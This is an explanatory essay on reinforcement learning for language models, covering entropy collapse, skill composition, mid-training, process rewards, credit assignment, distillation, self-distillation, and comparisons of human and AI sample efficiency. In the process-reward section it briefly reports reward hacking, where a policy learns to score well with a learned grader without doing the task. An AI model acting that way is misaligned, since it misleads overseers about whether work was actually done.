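If models lose variety during training, preserving it might let them learn more. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

NVIDIA's ProRL method is designed to prevent entropy collapse, in which a model settles early on a narrow set of answers and stops exploring. It samples more randomly, lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster and keeps GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Whenever progress stalls, the developers replace the reference copy with a more recent version so that the penalty doesn't keep the model from improving.

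Single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains alone don't refute the findings of Yue and colleagues, who also found large improvements at one attempt. NVIDIA's separate paper on ProRL makes the stronger claim that the trained model solved some tasks on which the starting model failed however many attempts it had.

### Can reward teach a model to combine skills?

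A model could also gain new abilities by combining old ones. If a solution has ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raised its accuracy to 90% per step, it would succeed 35% of the time, even if it had never solved a ten-step problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving steps that the model can already practise.

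Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, make the stronger claim that a model which knows individual functions can learn to compose them through reinforcement learning, and they count this as a new skill. They used 24 invented basic functions that transform strings of letters, so the model could not have seen the answers in pretraining. A problem can nest these functions inside one another.

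*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics by linking two problems so that the model needs the first answer to solve the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on linked pairs scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% for one trained on single problems. At 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. The models had never trained on chains of three, so what they learned from pairs carried over to longer chains.

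Neither result shows that the base model would have failed with many more attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tests this in an artificial language of symbol-rewriting rules, where the researchers knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. After reinforcement learning that graded only the final answer as pass or fail, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Training only on the model's own correct answers helped at first, but the gains levelled off. This is the clearest recent evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities, although the setting is far simpler than natural language.

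Several experiments found little or no learning of this kind. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on these skills but struggled with problems that required two of them together. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising single operations on data structures was not enough to teach models to combine them.

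*Select and Improve* (2026) isolated one possible reason, which is that the model has already seen skills combined before reinforcement learning begins. One model first saw some examples that combined two arithmetic problems, while another saw only the individual skills. Both were then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. The first improved substantially, but the second didn't improve at all. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings. One possible explanation is that a general language model has already been trained on many nested functions in ordinary text and code, so it doesn't have to discover that functions can be combined.

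Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) reconcile much of this evidence in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained small models from scratch on word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations, then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

On problems of two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised accuracy with one attempt but not with 128 attempts (pass@128), the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, improved pass@128 on those problems and also on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too easy or much too hard.

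The base models in the pass@k dispute had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which left less room for reinforcement learning to extend the range of problems they could solve. Reinforcement learning can extend that range, but it seems to do so in small steps, each of which requires some successful attempts to reinforce.

### Why developers add mid-training

Ordinary web text contains few examples of some tasks developers care about, such as an agent using tools for several hours. A model trained only on such text may almost never succeed at these tasks, which leaves reinforcement learning with little to reward. Many developers therefore add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model usually still learns to predict the next token, but on data closer to the later tasks, with more worked reasoning and instructions.

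A small amount of relevant pretraining data can be enough for reinforcement learning to succeed. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested whether models could transfer their arithmetic to word problems with a different kind of story. When the new stories made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not produce this transfer. At 1% it did, even on problems that required 20 operations, although the pretraining examples with the new stories required only two. In a separate test with a fixed computing budget, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

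The difference is larger when success is very rare at the start. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used string problems that chain four functions. Reinforcement learning alone was still below 3% accuracy after 80 million tokens. Supervised training on composed examples, which served as demonstrations, reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%. The two stages together used half as many tokens as reinforcement learning alone.

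Mid-training can be a large part of a developer's budget. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, describe experiments at the Chinese company Tencent that used 500 billion tokens for pretraining and another 100 billion for mid-training. They also tested what kind of starting policy best suits reinforcement learning. They adjusted the prediction loss to make some models spread their probability more widely, which might help them explore, and others more confident in the correct token.

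The more confident models did better after reinforcement learning. Variety in a model's answers helps only if some of them are good, and small probabilities of choosing a wrong token add up over a long solution.

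## Can a delayed reward be turned into denser feedback?

Good pretraining makes successes more frequent, but each attempt still gets only one score. Developers would prefer a score for every step or token. A pass-or-fail score carries at most 1 bit of information, so any extra information must come from another source, such as human graders, a simulator, the known answer, error messages or a stronger model.

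### Marking each step

A process reward scores an intermediate step, and an outcome reward scores the final result. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Human markers labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. In the algebra problem, a marker would accept the squaring and the fourth-degree equation but reject the step that adds up all four roots.

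The team used the labels to train a process reward model, a language model that estimates the probability that each step is right. It scores a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities, so ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60. The markers stopped at the first mistake, so the only information they added to a pass/fail label was that mistake's location. If the mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, its location adds 3.3 bits of information to a fail label.

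To test the reward model, the team had a version of GPT-4 write 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent exams, then used the reward model to choose one solution per question. The chosen solution was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final results and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, but process labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that kept the data the same.

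Lightman and colleagues did not use their reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. That kind of training turned out to be the harder part. DeepSeek tried process rewards while developing R1 and dropped them. It reported that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. A learned grader can also lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to score well without doing the task, and retraining the grader takes more compute. DeepSeek still considered process reward models good at picking the best of several answers, which is the use Lightman and colleagues had tested.

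Developers can avoid human labels by running the model many times from each step and counting how often it succeeds. This takes a lot of compute. With eight runs from each of an agent's 64 turns, a single attempt needs 512 further runs, though most are shorter than the original.

The way the counts are converted into rewards also matters. Suppose a task has two steps. Route A leads to success 90% of the time. Route B succeeds exactly when the model gets the second step right, which it currently does half the time. The model takes the two routes equally often, so its chance of success at the start of the task is 70%.

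| | Chance after step 1 | Chance after step 2 | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Route B, done right | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Route B is better once the model has learned the second step. Rewarding each step by the chance of success would still teach the model to take route A, whereas rewarding the change in that chance favours route B. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that rewarding these changes always leads to the right policy if they are measured accurately, whichever policy the developer uses to measure them.

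### Searching ahead

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, gets a training target for every move from a game that ends in a single win, draw or loss. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations, which follow promising lines of play a few moves further and evaluate the positions they reach. Good moves get more simulations. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but 560 of the 800 simulations went to it, the network is trained to give that move a probability of 70%.

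After the game, the program trains the network to minimise

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

at every position, where $z$ is the final result and $\pi(a)$ is the search's probability for move $a$. (A further term keeps the weights small.) The second part is the same loss as in pretraining, with the search in place of the textbook. The network learns to recommend immediately what it previously found only by searching, and the next search starts from a better network.

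The extra information comes from the rules of the game, which let the program work out exactly what position any move leads to and try the move without committing to it. This takes a lot of computing power. DeepMind used 5,000 processors to play the training games and 64 to train the network.

DeepSeek tried a similar search for R1 without success. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of over 100,000. DeepSeek therefore had to limit the search, and the model got stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also struggled to train a value function good enough to guide the search. Agents have the further problem that some of their actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

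### Working out credit afterwards

An agent's training data often include the right answer, which an ordinary reward hardly uses. Tao and colleagues use it to score every tool call of a web-search agent. Their method, TRACE, keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and checks after each call how well this copy can predict the right answer from everything the agent has read so far. If the agent opens a page that contains the evidence, the answer becomes easier to predict and the call gets credit.

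Let $\ell_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls. TRACE calculates the remaining gap, $d_k=-\ell_k+0.1$, and gives the next call the credit

$$\delta_k=\ln\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

Halving the gap earns 0.69 whether the gap was large or small. The first three calls of a long attempt might go as follows.

| Call | Gap before | Gap after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and finds a link | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.02 |
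| Opens the right page | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.61 |
| Opens a misleading page | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.69 |

These credits are temporal-difference errors, with the frozen copy replacing a trained critic. They add up to $\ln(5.1/2.0)=0.94$, which depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't raise the total by adding pointless searches.

But the first search gets almost no credit, even though it found the link. TRACE therefore takes a weighted average of each call's credit and the credits of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, which raises the first search's credit to 0.35. It then adds a fifth of this average to the usual GRPO advantage. Unlike plain GRPO, TRACE can then learn from a group of attempts that all fail, provided some got closer to the answer.

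On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, TRACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2 to 35.6. GRPO, which rewarded only the final result, reached 30.0, so the outcome reward alone accounts for about 80% of the gain. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 8.4 before training, 36.4 with GRPO and 42.6 with TRACE. These comparisons mostly rest on single training runs, so it is reassuring that TRACE also beat GRPO on the three other benchmarks at both model sizes.

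The extra credit helped only in moderation. When Tao and colleagues gave it too much weight, the smaller model's score fell to 31.1, and when they spread credit over too many later calls, it fell to 28.9, below plain GRPO. The method also needs a short, known answer. A programming task may have many correct solutions that span several files, so the probability of any one solution may be a poor measure of progress.

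*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, a method that shows the model how a successful attempt ended and recalculates the probability of each action it took. An action gets more credit if its new probability is above the average for that attempt. Recalculating the probabilities took only 8.3% of training time because the model scores existing text instead of writing more.

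With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of simulated household tasks and 73.8% of online shopping tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. But an earlier method, GiGPO, had already reached 90.8% and 72.8%. GiGPO compares actions taken in the same situation during different attempts, which is possible in the household tasks because situations recur. Situations rarely recur in web search, and Tao and colleagues found that GiGPO did slightly worse than GRPO there.

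Zhang's survey counts 56 credit-assignment methods for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026, of which 31 are wholly or partly for agents. Besides hindsight methods, the methods include process reward models, repeated runs from intermediate points, and Shapley values, which divide a shared result according to each contributor's average effect. The survey does not rank the methods, because the experiments differ too much.

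### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model rates text that the student wrote, gives much denser feedback. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a version that takes a one-line change to some existing reinforcement-learning code. It replaces the advantage with

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t}).$$

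If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.005, the advantage is −4.6. If both give it the same probability, the advantage is 0. Each token's advantage depends only on that token, so the student can learn from an attempt before finishing it, and the teacher can score the text in a single pass.

One of the lab's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is 0 because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low ratings to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning but not to the final wrong answer, which was predictable from the reasoning before it.

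The lab started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained to imitate 400,000 worked solutions and scored 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The lab estimates that further imitation would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computing, but this estimate extends a trend from 400,000 examples to 2 million. Alibaba's Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting both from a model that scored 55.0%. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

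The tenfold saving does not count the training of the teacher, which had itself learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, also found that distilling from a higher-scoring teacher may still fail to improve the student. The two models need compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher must have abilities that the student's training has not already covered.

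### Learning from error messages

A developer at the frontier may have no stronger model to use as a teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses the model as its own teacher by giving it information that it lacked when it wrote its answer. For example, when a program fails a test, the computer may report a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it. GRPO discards these details and uses only a score of 0.

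Their method, SDPO, puts the report $f$ into the model's prompt and has the model rate its original attempt again. Every possible token $\hat o_t$ at each position gets the advantage

$$A_t(\hat o_t)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat o_t\mid q,f,o_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}.$$

Tokens that the model rates higher after seeing the feedback become more likely, and tokens it rates lower become less likely. In one example, the model wrote a function that listed the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was that $n$ should not be included. The model's ratings changed at only a few tokens, near the mistake. The method needs one extra scoring pass, which is much faster than writing a new attempt.

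On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. SDPO can also learn before its first success. On problems that the model solved less than 3% of the time even with 64 attempts, training on a single problem's error messages found a solution in about a third of the attempts that repeated sampling needed. Such problems are close to the combination lock for a learner that only gets rewards, but error messages give hints about what to try next.

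The evidence is weaker when the only feedback is a score. SDPO then shows the model one of its own successful attempts at the same problem as a guide to what went wrong in a failed one. Across science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. But most of that gap comes from one model's chemistry results (80.0% against 56.7%), and GRPO was ahead in three of the ten comparisons after five hours of training.

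Other researchers have varied what the model sees. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model write a second answer after reading a critique, then trains it to give the improved answer on the first attempt. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies self-distillation to agents and lets the copy of the model that acts as teacher see what happened after each action. All of these methods depend on the model's ability to understand the feedback, and Hübotter and colleagues found that the gains from SDPO grew with model size.

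### Rewarding the prediction of text

Another approach is to shorten the delay by choosing different tasks. In what Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) call reinforcement pre-training, the model reads part of a text, reasons about how it might continue and then predicts the next token. It earns 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. Any document can therefore supply thousands of graded tasks, and the reward comes after one stretch of reasoning instead of a long project. (The paper's first figure turns LeCun's cake, with its single cherry on top, into a "cherry cake".)

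The experiment by Dong and colleagues was narrower than the name suggests. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and trained it on the text of 4,428 mathematics problems and their solutions. They kept only tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict. On the hardest group of tokens, the trained model's accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 20.4% for the original model predicting the next token without reasoning.

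The trained model also outscored the original after both went through a further round of ordinary reinforcement learning, by 58.3% to 52.7% on 200 test questions. Most of that lead existed before the round, when the scores were 56.3% and 51.2%.

Reinforcement pre-training takes a lot of compute because the model makes eight attempts at each token, with up to about 8,000 tokens of reasoning in each. It may write about 64,000 tokens to get at most 8 bits of feedback, while ordinary pretraining gives the model the correct token after a single pass. The extra compute is worthwhile only for tokens where reasoning helps, such as those in the next line of a proof. The method is therefore more useful as a way to find more tasks for reinforcement learning than as a replacement for pretraining.

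### What do missing step rewards cost in theory?

Given these gains, one might expect a proof that learning from final results is inherently much harder. Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it isn't. In their setting, a learner has $n$ recorded attempts, and the score of each is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps. The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, then trains on them as if they were real. With high probability, its estimate of any policy's average score is off by at most about

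$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\ln N}{n}},$$

leaving out constants, where $T$ is the number of steps and $N$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the policy takes some action in some situation more often than the recorded attempts do.

$C$ concerns single steps. Suppose there are 20 steps, each with one possible situation and two actions, and the actions in the recorded attempts were chosen at random. A policy with a fixed action at each step takes that action twice as often as the records do, so $C$ is 2. Researchers had generally assumed that outcome-only learning depended on the same ratio for the entire sequence, which is 1,048,576 here because only one recorded attempt in 1,048,576 would match all of the policy's actions.

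Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much extra data a learner needs when it gets only total rewards and can't collect new data. If each step can earn up to 1 point and the data has good coverage, this learner needs about $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best score, and no algorithm can do better. The known lower limit for a learner that gets every step's reward is $T^3/\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller by a factor of $T$. Ren and Xie attribute this difference to combining $T$ rewards into one number.

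Both results hold only when the total reward is the sum of per-step rewards. Ren and Xie show that if an attempt succeeds only when every step is right, as with the combination lock, the learner may need about $2^T$ attempts, even when $C$ is only 2. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found an exponential gap between outcome-only and step-by-step feedback for learners that collect their own data, although it gives an efficient algorithm for cases with good coverage.

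Language models don't fit the favourable conditions very well. Whether a proof is correct depends more on getting every step right than on adding up points for each step, though a model that notices its mistakes can recover from some of them. A language model's situation is also all the text so far, so the last situation contains the entire attempt. Jia and colleagues point out that covering single steps then becomes essentially as demanding as covering whole attempts, which removes the advantage of their theorem.

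Even where the theorems apply, they are compatible with the practical gains from step-level feedback. Theorists consider a factor of $T$ modest, but for an agent that takes 64 turns it could mean 64 times as many attempts. GRPO also doesn't infer step rewards from the totals, and Jia and colleagues suspect that weak algorithms explain much of any gap seen in practice. Most importantly, the theorems cover two ways of reporting the same rewards, whereas TRACE, SDPO and on-policy distillation add information that the outcome doesn't contain.

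### When the denser feedback is wrong

Denser feedback usually comes from an estimate of which steps help, and the estimate can be wrong. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) tested the estimates made by PPO's critics. An agent tried several actions from the same point in a task and finished the task several times after each one, to check whether the critic ranked the actions in the same order as the real results. On household and shopping tasks, the critic's rankings got worse as the end of the task got further away, and they were close to chance for the most distant third of decisions. A final reward gives the least guidance for these early decisions.

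More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. Zhang gives an example in which an agent always picks whichever of two actions suits a hidden condition, and always succeeds. One of the actions might have worked under both conditions, but no one can tell from the records which one, or even which action is better on average. To find out, a developer has to return to the same state and try the other action, as Liu and colleagues did, which requires an environment that can be reset.

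Training also reinforces outputs that score well because of an error in the feedback. Thinking Machines Lab calls its teacher's feedback "unhackable" because a student can score well only by writing what the teacher would probably have written. This rules out one kind of exploit, but a student that matches its teacher will also repeat the teacher's mistakes, and this version of the method doesn't check the final answer.

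TRACE and HCAPO reduce the risk by adding their step scores to the outcome reward instead of replacing it. Liu and colleagues also adjust the weight of the added signal during training. Their critic also predicts whether the agent will eventually succeed, and changes in this prediction count toward a step's credit only to the extent that recent predictions were accurate. If the critic does no better than always predicting the average success rate, the weight falls to zero and the agent learns as it would with ordinary PPO. The method raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the other methods they tested.

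## Do people learn from less data than AI systems?

People appear to need far less data than AI systems. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million between birth and adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If we count each token as one word, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens uses 50,000 times as much text as a person takes in by adulthood, and a model trained on 100 trillion uses 500,000 times as much.

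These figures are for pretraining, which involves no rewards, so late rewards can't be the only thing that makes models slow learners.

The ratio is an imperfect measure of sample efficiency (how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill), because people and models end up with different skills. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen points out that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, and that probably nobody alive could match a modern model's general knowledge. Some of the extra text therefore goes toward learning things that people never learn.

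Comparing single skills avoids part of this problem. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as training. Sixteen years contain roughly 90,000 waking hours, so this implies about 100 million to a billion hours of driving. A total that large must include nearly everything the cars recorded, and much of it was probably too uneventful to be useful for training. The companies also need their cars to drive more safely than a teenager who has just passed a driving test. Still, these corrections seem unlikely to remove the whole gap.

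### What players already know

Video games allow a fairer test, because a person and a program can play the same game for the same reward. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a small game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Players got no instructions, and no reward until they finished. Forty people took just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 actions. A reinforcement-learning program designed for rare rewards, which got a bonus for exploring situations it could not yet predict, needed about 4 million actions, or 1,300 times as many. A standard method without the bonus had not come close to finishing the game after 10 million steps.

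When the team redrew the game with unfamiliar textures, a new group of people needed 6,500 actions, while the program still needed about 4 million. The team then made a larger game, with a key, a door, spikes and an enemy, and hid different cues in different versions. They recruited 120 people for each version.

| Change to the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
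| Ordinary-looking ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain objects sit among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people moved almost at random. So many gave up that the team raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many participants said they could finish only by memorising the game. Misleading cues also slowed players more than missing ones. When the enemy and spikes looked like coins and ice cream, and the key and door looked like hazards, players took 6.1 minutes, compared with 4.3 when the objects were plain blocks.

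To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues hid the same cues in the small game and trained the program on each version. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference, but making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of actions the program needed. The team attributes this to the program's convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image and so tends to treat similar-looking things alike.

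Familiar cues therefore explain a good part of human speed, but probably not all of it. Hiding them slowed people about 11-fold in the larger game. If it slowed them as much in the small one, they would still need only about 1/120 as many actions as the program. But even the 20-minute players knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a figure left. The researchers also built a version that reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, which they themselves found extremely hard despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

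Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, the researchers hid rewards in empty space. People headed straight for the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Did evolution do the pretraining?

A common defence of AI systems is that evolution pretrained people over billions of years. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store what such pretraining would have learned. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. (The genome is smaller than he says, because its letters, of which there are about 3 billion, need only two bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes in total.) He thinks evolution found good settings for the learning process and good objectives for it to pursue, but the brain still has to learn the equivalent of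 parameters within a lifetime.

This is a strong argument against the idea that people inherit anything like a trained network, but a useful assumption can take up very little space. In the small game, assuming that similar-looking things behave alike cut the number of actions the program needed by about half, and a programmer can build that assumption into a network with a few lines of code. There is room for a great many such assumptions in 0.75 gigabytes.

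People also learn from much more than words. Patel estimates that everything they see, hear and touch by adulthood is equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap to between 100 and 10,000 times. But he and Branwen doubt that the extra data explains much, because blind and deaf people miss a large share of it and are about as intelligent as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. Branwen adds that most sensory data is redundant. Someone sitting in front of a screen, for example, sees nearly the same picture from one moment to the next.

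The evidence from blind and deaf people shows that the quantity of sensory data matters little, but it doesn't show that people could do without experience outside language. A blind child still picks things up, drops them and finds out what happens, and a deaf child can watch them fall. If several senses can teach the same basic facts, losing one may make little difference, but a model trained only on text has none of them.

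Another possible explanation is that people choose their own data. A child can ask about what it doesn't understand, which a model in pretraining can't do. In theory this could save an enormous amount of data. Branwen is sceptical because children choose rather badly. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and they often explore a new game more or less at random.

### Practising inside a prediction

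An agent with a world model can learn more from the same experience, because it can also learn from the predicted results of actions it never takes.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learns this way. One network compresses what is on the screen into a short description, or state. Another predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. Before each move, the program searches through imagined continuations, then trains its policy to recommend the moves that the search rated highest. AlphaZero learned from its searches in much the same way, but it was given the rules of its games, whereas EfficientZero has to learn to predict what its moves will do.

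The training loss at each step combines four errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_t=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}+\lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}}.$$

The constants $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$ set how much each error counts. The reward and state terms compare the program's predictions with what happened. The policy and value terms compare its recommendations and estimates with the results of the search. The state term is self-supervised prediction, so the program gets feedback at every step even when the game gives no reward.

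Wang and colleagues tested the program on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play for each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its mean score was 2.43 and its median 1.29. MuZero, a predecessor that plans in a learned model but lacks the state term, averaged 0.56 with the same amount of play. The first EfficientZero, which added the state term along with other changes, averaged 1.95. Programs can also get such results without a world model. BBF, which uses a larger network and reuses its experience more often instead of planning, had a mean of 2.25, although its median was lower at 0.92.

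EfficientZero V2's results varied widely between games. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26, and two of those, Breakout and Demon Attack, contribute about 40% of the mean. It did very badly on some games that have rare rewards or require long plans. In Private Eye, a detective game, it scored 100 points and the human player scored 69,571. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to keep surfacing for air, it scored 1,974 and the human scored 42,055. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road to earn a point, and the program never earned any, although the first EfficientZero averaged 21.8. A world model can't learn to predict a reward that the agent has never received, so imagined practice helps little with a problem like the combination lock.

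The Dreamer programs use world models for longer tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Every copy the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at 20 actions a second. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, but that measures their skill, not how quickly they learned. By switching off parts of the training signal, the researchers found that Dreamer's internal representations depended mostly on predicting what it would see and much less on reward.

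*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent, Dreamer 4, that learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no practice in the game itself. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict the rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, it practised those tasks by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions. Each imagined run began at a moment from the recordings, and a value function estimated the rewards that would come after the run ended.

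In 1,000 one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained Google model that handles images and text, learned only by imitation and made the pickaxe 11% of the time. OpenAI's agent VPT, trained on 270,000 hours of video, rarely got further than making sticks. Dreamer 4 had some help, since its prompts named each intermediate task in order. But getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had obtained one after learning only from recordings.

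Dreamer 4 could also learn from videos that came without a record of what the players pressed. Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video. On one measure of image accuracy, the world model still got 85% of the benefit of having all the actions, and on another it got 100%. A learner can evidently find out a lot about how a world works just by watching. Years of watching from the passenger seat may help prepare a teenager to drive in the same way.

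### Does imagined practice count?

World models reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs, but the agent still has to practise. When EfficientZero V2 controlled simulated robots, it considered 32 imagined states before each action. Over 100,000 real actions, that adds up to 3.2 million imagined states. The program also ran further searches when it revisited old experience.

An engineer whose robot breaks when it falls has good reason to count only its real actions, but for a comparison with people, it makes more sense to count imagined ones too. People can also rehearse in their heads, but this takes time, and they learn little from their surroundings while they do it. If people imagine driving at roughly the speed of real driving, a teenager might add another 20 or even 100 hours to the 20 at the wheel, but not 20,000. World models would then be a way to replace real data with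 computing, but they wouldn't explain how people manage with so little of either. This argument would be weaker if the brain also rehearsed unconsciously and much faster than real life, which is possible but hard to measure.

Reinforcement learning on language models makes little use of planning in a separate world model. Many of the tasks have little need for it, because running a program's tests takes less work than predicting their results.

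### Would a bigger network need less data?

People may learn from less data because the brain is a larger network than any current language model. Patel gives rough figures of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, for the brain and 5 trillion parameters for a leading model. Larger networks usually learn more from each example, and this was also true of Dreamer, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

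We can estimate how much size would help from a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 language models:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$L$ is the prediction loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The term with $N$ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the term with $D$ is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model the team trained to test its conclusions.

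Training takes computing in proportion to $N$ times $D$. For a fixed amount of computing, the loss is lowest when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha}=\beta B/D^{\beta}$. Now suppose we start from such a model and make the network infinitely large. The term with $N$ disappears, so the data term can grow by the same amount without changing the loss. If $D'$ is the number of tokens that we now need, then

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}}=\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}=\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},
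\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\frac{D}{D'}=\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

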